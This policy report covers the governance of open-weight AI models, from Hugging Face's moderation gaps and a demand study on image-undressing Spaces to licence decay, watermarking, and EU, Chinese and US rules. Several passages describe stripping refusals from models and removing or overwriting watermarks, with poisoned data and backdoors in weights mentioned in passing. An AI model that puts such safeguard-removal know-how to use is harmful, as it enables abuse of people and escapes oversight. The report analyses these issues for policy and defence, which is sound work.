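Hugging Face also offers Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. When a Space runs on the company's computers, Hugging Face can filter requests or switch the Space off, much as the developer of a closed model can. It has far less control over a model file that someone has downloaded.

Hugging Face was making little use of that control in the summer of 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that make images or video. They found that 3 percent checked the output for forbidden content and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. They also asked the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and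 seven did. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, noted that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

To measure demand, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error. In one week the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, and 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7 percent, or roughly 50 requests, involved a minor.

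The researchers consider 73 percent a low estimate because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. But people whose requests ChatGPT or Gemini has refused have more reason to try Hugging Face, so the figure may not apply to image editing in general. A language model classified the requests, people checked only some of the results, and the researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even so, the numbers are too large to dismiss as isolated abuses.

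Hassan's letter cites press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards and said it could not technically filter requests across the whole platform. That may be true of every Space, since each runs its owner's code, but it is a weaker excuse for the most popular tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models with one short request, and Hugging Face could do the same before promoting a tool. It could also require a filter on image-editing Spaces that run on its machines. Stable Diffusion comes with a ready-made filter, which most of the few Spaces that checked their output already used.

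Rules based on a tool's purpose would miss much of this problem. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, making sexual images of people without their consent, and GitHub considers how a project is configured and marketed. The policy covers a tool openly marketed for undressing people, but it is less useful against an ordinary photo editor that will do so on request, so sites also need to test how tools behave.

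### Models with their refusals removed

Language models present the same difficulty. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These are only about 0.2 percent of the site's models, but some are altered copies of the strongest open models.

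Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but it does not clearly ban models that never refuse. In October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found in November that similarly advertised models were still available, and that the same uploader was offering others described as unrestricted. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only that one version.

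There are reasonable arguments for allowing such models. Security teams need a model that will examine attack code, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, and researchers study altered models to learn how refusals work. A ban also would not stop criminals from removing refusals themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals yourself is still different from distributing such models to everyone. The difference is greatest for very large models, which few people can alter.

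A site could gate these copies instead of deleting them, requiring people to identify themselves to get access. An older statement by Hugging Face lists gating and lower visibility among its possible responses to a high-risk model. Gating would slightly inconvenience security professionals and stop some impulsive misuse, but it would do little against an organised group, which needs only one member or accomplice to pass the check.

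### Licences that restrict use

Some developers try to control misuse through the licence. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let people use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. According to the think tank CEPA, an annex usually lists these restrictions in about 13 provisions. BLOOM's licence, for instance, forbids using the model to exploit minors or give medical advice. Anyone who shares an altered copy must pass on the same restrictions. Meta's Llama licences and Google's Gemma licence also restrict use, with their own terms.

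Permissive licences leave such matters to the law. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a single licence that covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data and lets people modify, share and deploy them freely. NVIDIA said it would use the licence for future versions of four model families. The Linux Foundation argues that ordinary software licences do not fit AI models well, while custom ones add restrictions and make the rules hard to follow. Without a shared licence, a company that combines models from five developers may have to reconcile five sets of terms.

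Licences have most influence on companies with lawyers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, says that for many organisations the licence is the first legal issue to settle. A bank may well reject a model because its terms forbid the planned use, but a fraudster who is already breaking the criminal law has little reason to worry about a licence. Use restrictions therefore matter most for legal uses that the developer considers irresponsible, such as automated decisions about people's benefits.

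It is also unclear whether courts would enforce these licences against everyone. Copyright requires a human author, but a training program sets a model's weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent but that weights are less likely than source code to qualify for copyright. Without it, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who gets a copy from a file-sharing network may never have agreed to them.

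Some developers release a model under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, and add a separate acceptable-use policy. The same paper argues that the two conflict, because Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use.

### How quickly restrictions disappear

Even an enforceable restriction helps only if people know about it. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces restrictions from models on Hugging Face to the models made from them. In October 2025, the researchers collected the records of 2,142,823 public models and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. They used a program to search the licence texts for restrictions on harmful use, and checked its results against 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified. In that check, 96 percent of the licences the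 program flagged contained such restrictions, and it flagged 91 percent of the licences that contained them.

They then took 1,916 original models with restrictions and traced 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. Fine-tuning a model is one step, and compressing the fine-tuned copy is another. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps, which can be written as:

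share remaining ≈ (1/2)^(steps ÷ 1.31)

If every original model starts with its restriction, about 20 percent of the descendants three steps away still show one.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could work out from public records which terms applied to a model. An outsider could do this for only 38 percent of models after one step and 9 percent after seven. A model that displays a licence can still fail this test if the licence of one of its ancestors is missing. The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the point where fewer than 20 percent of models pass the test, which is at seven steps.

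Merged models are a particular problem because their parents may have conflicting licences. When only some parents had restrictions, 6.6 percent of the merged models had a permissive licence, compared with 4.5 percent when all the parents had restrictions. The effect is small, and differences in the models' ages may explain part of it. Missing information is a much bigger cause of the overall decline.

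Licence terms last better in open software than in open AI models. On PyPI, the main library of Python packages, they also weakened over the first two steps from a package with strict sharing rules, but then roughly levelled off. A program that uses a package normally names it in a list that other software can read. A fine-tuned model is built from its parent but contains no such list, so each developer has to state the parent and the licence again.

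Restrictions are even less likely to survive when someone builds an application on a model. *Don't Trust the Label* found that AI-specific licences survived only 4.2 percent of these steps, whereas permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1 percent of cases.

Hugging Face could improve its licence records. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that automatically gives an unlabelled model its parents' terms. The rule had no effect when it covered fewer than half of the unlabelled models, partly because many have no ancestor with a known licence. A second rule required every model to declare a licence and treated models of unknown origin as restricted. When applied to three quarters of the unlabelled models, it moved the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average.

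The second rule would make the records more complete, but it would also label some models as restricted when no developer had asked for that. A complete record mainly helps companies that want to obey the licence but currently cannot find out its terms, since it does not make anyone comply.

### GLM-5.3's licence for large hosts

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 instead places a condition only on very large hosting companies. Noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the licence as almost identical to the short, permissive MIT licence, apart from one clause. That clause covers companies that sell access to the model in a way that gives customers real control over its inputs, settings or training. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, the company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how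 to conduct it.

The clause exempts companies that build the model into a specific feature of their own product and companies that only pass requests to another host. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* concludes that the clause targets the largest cloud companies and has no practical effect on medium-sized businesses.

Large hosts are a sensible target because they can see which models their customers run, have staff to act on abuse, and are unlikely to ignore a licence. But the clause does not require smaller hosts to do anything, so a customer can go to one of them if a large host turns them away. The clause also does not apply to the smaller version of the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence. According to noze, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times by 2 September and the full model 94,403 times.

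Z.ai also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells access to the model and would be reviewing its competitors. An independent reviewer with published criteria would make the condition easier to trust. The clause prevents GLM-5.3 from meeting the definition of open source, because some users need the developer's permission.

### Tracing models and their output

Better tracing could help a host recognise a banned model under a new name, or help an investigator find out which model produced a fake image. Each method provides only part of the answer:

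| Method | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A watermark in the weights | That a file comes from a marked model | The investigator needs the file, and further changes can damage the mark |
| A watermark in the output | That a marked model probably produced a text or image | A private user can switch it off or train it away |
| Comparison of two models | That one probably came from the other | It does not identify who made or used the copy |
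| Monitoring of a service | What users asked for and what the model did | It needs an operator who keeps records |

A watermark in the weights is a hidden pattern that the developer adds during training. In an early method, published by Yusuke Uchida and colleagues in 2017, the developer chooses a secret calculation and trains the model so that applying the calculation to the weights gives a particular string of ones and zeros. In their tests, the mark survived fine-tuning and the removal of many weights. In 2019, Tianhao Wang and Florian Kerschbaum showed that the method left traces in the statistics of the weights, which an attacker could use to detect the mark and overwrite it.

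Watermarks in the output are more useful for spotting fakes, because an investigator needs only the text or picture. A closed service can add them on its own servers. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model can skip that step, and can fine-tune or edit the weights to remove a labelling mechanism built into them. The mark then remains mostly on content from people who were not trying to hide anything.

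Comparing models can reveal copying without the developer's cooperation, since a fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of the original's weights and behaviour. Three people presented a model called Llama3-V, and in June 2024 the Chinese company ModelBest accused them of copying one of its own models. Both models could read ancient characters on bamboo strips, an ability ModelBest had trained into its model using unpublished images, and they made similar mistakes. Two of the three apologised and withdrew the model.

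Researchers are trying to automate this kind of comparison. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) uses models' characteristics to fill in missing records, and lists conflicts that a complete family tree would reveal, such as a copy of a RAIL-licensed model that leaves out the restrictions on use. A hosting site could run such a check on each upload and ask the uploader to correct the record. The method is less reliable when someone trains a new model on another model's answers, because the two may not share any weights.

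NIST, the US standards agency, published a report in March 2026 on monitoring AI systems after deployment. Monitoring gives the most detail about actual use, but it does not reach private copies. Tracing therefore helps most with careless companies and uploaders who need a public site.

### Private companies as regulators

Stricter moderation would give more power to companies that the public did not choose and cannot easily challenge. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories. It needs some flexibility because a written list will not cover every new kind of model, but this means uploaders cannot know in advance what it will remove.

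Hugging Face's past decisions have sometimes looked arbitrary. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the site had removed models imitating China's leader but kept similar ones of the American president. Civitai's ban was consistent but very broad, and the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin that people could have used for satire. Payment processors had more influence over that ban than the women in the pictures did, and no one could vote on the ban or appeal to the processors.

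NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face adds a conflict of interest, because NVIDIA sells processors and makes its own open models. Huang promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need NVIDIA hardware. Outsiders could check these promises more easily if the site published how it ranks models and why it removes them.

Users can complain to Hugging Face about a moderation decision, and ConductAtlas describes a further route for disputes under European law. The European Commission said in July that it was examining the AI Forensics findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Hugging Face could publish regular figures on reports, removals and successful appeals without waiting for a regulator, and these would show whether it was removing too much or too little.

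Uploaders who disagree with a site's decisions can move elsewhere. This limits any one site's power to censor, but it also kept the Civitai models available. If the leading sites shared a list of banned files, their removals would be more effective, but an innocent uploader would find it much harder to escape a mistaken entry.

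## What do governments already require of open models?

As of December 2026, the European Union, China and the United States all let developers publish a model's weights without first passing a government safety test. The EU comes closest to requiring one, as developers of the largest models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. China has binding rules for online AI services and mostly advisory ones for model safety. Since October 2026, it has also required developers to register some releases as technology exports. The US federal government relies on voluntary reviews that apparently exclude open models, while a California law covers both open and closed models.

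### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Whoever puts the model on the EU market is its "provider", even if they are based outside the EU. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the market.

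Open-source providers escape some of the duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Exempt | Required |
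| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack | Does not apply | Required |

The exemption exists because outsiders who can examine an open model's weights and design have less need of separate documentation. But publishing the weights does not show what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright, so those two duties remain.

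To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research, forbid commercial use, or require special permission from companies with very many users. GLM-5.3 might not qualify because its licence has a clause on the largest cloud companies, but GLM-5.3-Flash should.

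### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm. The exemption for open models does not cover these models, because openness does not reduce the danger. According to the Act's preamble, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such a model from the rules.

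Regulators cannot easily measure "abilities" in general, so the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate for language models is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used for each token × tokens of training text

Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the base of its R1 model, uses only 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold, although R1 was much better than Llama at difficult reasoning.

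The threshold can thus cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one that its developer trained more efficiently. Under the Act, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as test results and number of users. But designation takes time, and the weights may already be public by then.

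A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that a model will reach it. According to the preamble, early notice is especially important for models that will be open-source, because compliance is harder to secure after release. The Commission can ask questions at that stage, but the provider does not have to wait for approval.

### The Code of Practice

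The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already followed the exemption for open-source models. Its transparency part excluded open-source models without systemic risk, its copyright part covered all general-purpose models, and its safety part covered only those with systemic risk.

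Developers who sign the Code agree to obey machine-readable instructions not to collect a website's text, and to give copyright holders a way to complain, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A small open-source developer has to consider copyright before training, since it cannot remove a book from weights that people have already downloaded.

The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices for managing systemic risk. The chapter covers four main dangers: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four. Each company sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, although the Commission can question the result. CFG, the Brussels group that proposed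 several levels of access to open models, complains in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that developers still have no common safety thresholds for open release.

The Code also exempts signatories from protecting a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it also means that each stronger open release reduces the number of closed models that companies must guard.

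Companies can refuse to sign. Meta did so in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. They remain bound by the Act and must show compliance another way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

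The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the order cannot remove copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The threat of a fine is therefore most useful before release. This threat is weaker against a foreign developer with no European office or customers, although the large hosting sites and cloud companies have both.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The proposal kept the open-source exemption and the 10²⁵ threshold.

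### When an adapter becomes a provider

The Act would be unworkable if everyone who fine-tuned a model took on all the duties of its original developer. The Commission's guidelines therefore use another computing threshold. Someone who adapts a model becomes the provider of the changed version if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

If an adapter does not know the original figure, which is often the case, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ calculations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without. An adapter who passes the limit has to document only the changes, such as new training data, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case the full safety duties apply to the changed model.

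The guidelines make an exception for models whose developer has clearly excluded the EU. If a European company builds such a model into a product, they treat that company as the model's provider. Anyone adapting a model therefore needs to check whether its licence excludes Europe before considering compute.

The one-third rule exempts almost everyone who adapts a model, as the Commission expected when it issued the guidelines. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training, so the person who does it does not become a provider, even if the result is much easier to misuse. The original developer has to consider such changes when it assesses a model with systemic risk, but under the rule nobody has that duty when the original model falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

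### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It released the third version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026, with contributions from research institutes and companies, according to a notice on the state news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because only the developer designs their safeguards, and outsiders can hardly audit the rules or adjust them to their own needs. It also warns about poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in weights, and flaws in the software libraries and plug-ins that developers combine with a model.

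Open-source developers have the same general responsibilities as other companies. They should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and match their precautions to the level of risk. The framework gives separate guidance to model developers, application builders, operators and users, which suits open-source AI because these are often different parties. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio website, officials and experts describe testing by the company, checks by an outside body and spot checks by regulators. Industry groups are supposed to circulate incident reports and draw up shared standards.

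In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data centre of the internet regulator, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. An open-source community that wants to follow the framework may therefore struggle to find anyone to check its work.

The framework is not binding by itself. Its stated aim is to build consensus, and it sets no penalty for noncompliance. But Chinese regulators often turn advice into technical standards, which companies must then meet to get other approvals. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the previous version focused far more on open-source models than the first, because Chinese developers were releasing so many.

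China's binding rules mostly concern services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to control what their systems produce, and many services need a security assessment and an official filing. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content. These rules do not apply to research or internal use with no public service. They clearly cover a developer that runs a public chatbot in China, but may not cover one that only uploads weights to a foreign site.

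### China's new export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Models trained on "important" national data would also be restricted, and the ministries would ban the export of models trained on "core" data.

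Open models would get easier treatment. Technology already public through an open release or a research paper would be exempt, so the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would stay available even though both have more than 2 trillion weights. Developers would need a licence for new open releases, but it would be automatic. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, from a state broadcaster's commentary account, 玉渊谭天, describes the process as little more than reporting the export before making it. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and APIs without a licence.

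The list is still a draft, but a temporary requirement to register exports in advance has taken effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above the proposed size limit, but its weights were still released in November.

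These rules give the government information about exports and a way to intervene, but they do not address whether a stranger could misuse the model. A developer could pass by showing that its training data were not sensitive, even if the model was very good at breaking into networks. The draft would, however, ban the export of AI that creates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both, so the draft's reach depends largely on whether officials apply these entries to general models or only to specialised tools. Lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told the state-media account that companies were waiting for clearer instructions.

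The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting open models flow for now while making clear that it can stop them. That seems right, though automatic licences also give companies some assurance that ordinary releases will continue.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance development and security for open models. Chinese policy has long demanded both. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which some foreign observers took as a decision to keep releasing strong models whatever the risk, but he also called for AI to stay secure and controllable.

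Chinese officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they presumably found the risks of those models acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will change their minds. People in China have to verify their identity to use large online platforms, the models come with some political limits built in, and the strongest ones need hardware that few individuals can afford. A serious cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

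Beijing also benefits greatly from openness. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that openness helps Chinese companies compensate for their shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to published weights. Banks, ministries and the army can run an open model offline, where no foreign supplier can switch it off.

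Cheung and Wang found growing support among Chinese scholars for tiered rules. At a discussion organised by China's top court in May 2026, the law professor Chen Bing proposed three levels. Developers would only have to file a notice for ordinary models, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive models would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The October draft also has several levels, but it sorts models mainly by size, rank, data and customers, and it has no test like Huang's.

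### The US federal review

The Trump administration began a safety review of advanced AI models in 2026 and has published very little about it. In August, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, described the review as voluntary and apparently limited to closed models. If so, the best Chinese open models and those of American companies such as Meta can reach American users without first undergoing an independent federal check. MacCarthy adds that the review is voluntary "in name only" for closed developers, because the government could threaten to impose export controls on a company that refuses.

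CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, has more experience testing open models than any other federal body. It can test models, advise other agencies, develop testing methods and make voluntary agreements with developers. It does not need a developer's agreement to test a model whose weights are public, because it can download them, as it did with GLM-5.2. But it cannot order a developer to hand over an unreleased model, delay a launch or fix a flaw. Its findings affect a release only if the developer, its customers or another agency acts on them.

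Federal policy otherwise favours open models. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to develop them. The Department of Energy has since launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote them, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026).

### What came of the plan to bar Chinese models

In July 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models. The administration accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. Proposals included a ban by country of origin and labels showing users where a model came from. NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association led a campaign against restrictions, and MacCarthy says the campaign also helped keep open models out of the federal review.

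No general ban had followed by late September, when Hedlin still called the government's approach to open weights an unanswered question. Some narrower restrictions exist. For example, Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. Such rules apply to public employees and leave private companies free to use the models.

A general ban would face legal as well as practical obstacles. US export rules do not normally cover publicly available technology. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and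 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) still sees some use for export controls if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

Export controls restrict what leaves the country, so the government would need a different legal basis to ban Chinese models from coming in. It would also have to act mainly against American hosting sites, cloud companies and business users.

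### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Llama 3.1 405B would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under SB 53. The law makes no exception for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which clearly includes publishing its weights.

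Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information with a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions, and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

- They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it.
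- With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside testers were involved.
- They must not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework.

All developers above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The larger companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up with little revenue can therefore train a very powerful open model and avoid the most demanding parts of the law.

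SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risk from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This is a legal version of marginal risk, and the baseline is a good one because a developer can point to a textbook that already contains the dangerous information, but not to a rival's open model.

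The California law may also cover models that the federal review leaves out. MacCarthy reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If Meta used enough computing power to train the model, it will have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the weights. California would not check that summary in advance or stop the release.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it focuses mainly on large developers of frontier models, open or closed, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal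 them.

Two other California laws cover people whom SB 53 does not. AB 2013 requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to publish a summary of its training data, including anyone who substantially changes a system by fine-tuning it. From January 2027, AB 853 will forbid sites that host model weights from knowingly offering image, video or audio generators that do not mark their output as artificial. Hugging Face would have to comply for its Californian visitors, though anyone who downloads a compliant model may still be able to remove the marking.

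### A small firm that republishes a model

Suppose a firm with 15 employees downloads a large open model, fine-tunes it to handle insurance claims and uploads the new weights to Hugging Face. The original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the model falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk. It uses 40 billion weights for each token, and the firm trains it on 500 million tokens of insurance documents:

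6 × 40 billion × 500 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations

Under the EU's guidelines, the firm would become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original amount of computation, or 10²⁵ calculations. It uses about one 80,000th of that.

| Where the rules apply | What the firm owes for publishing the weights | What would add to its duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | No provider's duties for the model | Selling a product built on it, or using a model whose developer excluded the EU |
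| China, if the firm is Chinese | Nothing binding under the safety framework, but possibly export registration | Offering a public chatbot, or training on "important" data |
| United States, federal law | No licence, test or review | A new law or a ban on the original model |
| California | Nothing under SB 53, but probably a training-data summary under AB 2013 | Using more than 10²⁶ calculations of its own |
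| New York | Nothing yet, and probably nothing after January 2027 | Becoming a large frontier developer |

Ordinary law still applies everywhere. If the insurance documents contain customers' medical details, European privacy law restricts how the firm may use them, and fine-tuning on them could put some of those details into weights that the firm can never take back. The firm must also follow the original model's licence. If it offers a chatbot to Europeans, it must tell them they are talking to a machine. If an insurer in Europe uses the model to price life or health cover, that counts as a high-risk use and will bring further duties once the rules for such uses apply.

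The training-data summary may be the hardest of these duties for such a small firm. The firm can describe its own documents, but it may not know what the original model was trained on, since few models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. The EU requires the original developer to publish a summary, which the firm could use, but models released before August 2025 may not have one until August 2027.

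The firm's duties would barely change if it also removed the model's refusals. Removing them would take little extra computing, so the firm would remain far below the European and Californian thresholds. The federal government would not review the altered copy, and China's proposed export conditions do not mention refusals. A hosting site could still take the copy down, and the firm might be liable if it knowingly helped a criminal. But none of these AI laws would require the firm to test what the altered model could do before publishing it.

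## Should capable open models need approval before release?

The main proposals in Washington differ on whether anyone should have the power to stop the release of a capable open model. More than 200 companies have opposed restrictions on open weights. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind want the most capable models, open or closed, to pass compulsory tests. OpenAI has supported parts of both positions. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

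None of them would ban open weights in general. But a compulsory test could be much harder for open models to pass, because closed developers can cite filters and monitoring that open developers cannot rely on.

### The July 2026 letter

The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" is dated 24 July 2026, when American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. It began with 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and credited Microsoft with organising them.

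*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published, argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on them without paying to train their own, lower prices through competition, and let customers keep control of their data. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

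The signatories ask the government to pay for computing power, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They say any protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". They do not reject compulsory testing outright. However, waiting for demonstrated harm works worst for open models, which cannot be withdrawn once the harm has been demonstrated.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched three days later, asks regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". In NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the alliance opposes blanket restrictions but supports rigorous evaluation and clear rules against malicious use. The consultancy Futurum only partly agrees. Its *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* points out that attackers get the same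 models, and that most corporate security teams lack the processors and skills to run a large model themselves.

Commercial interests explain some of this support. Wider use of open models would increase sales of NVIDIA's chips, as Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune. But commercial interests do not explain every signature, since EleutherAI, the research group that helped to test data filtering, does not sell chips and also signed.

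### Amodei's and Hassabis's plans for compulsory tests

Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He proposed three other measures: tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control, but he did not agree that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

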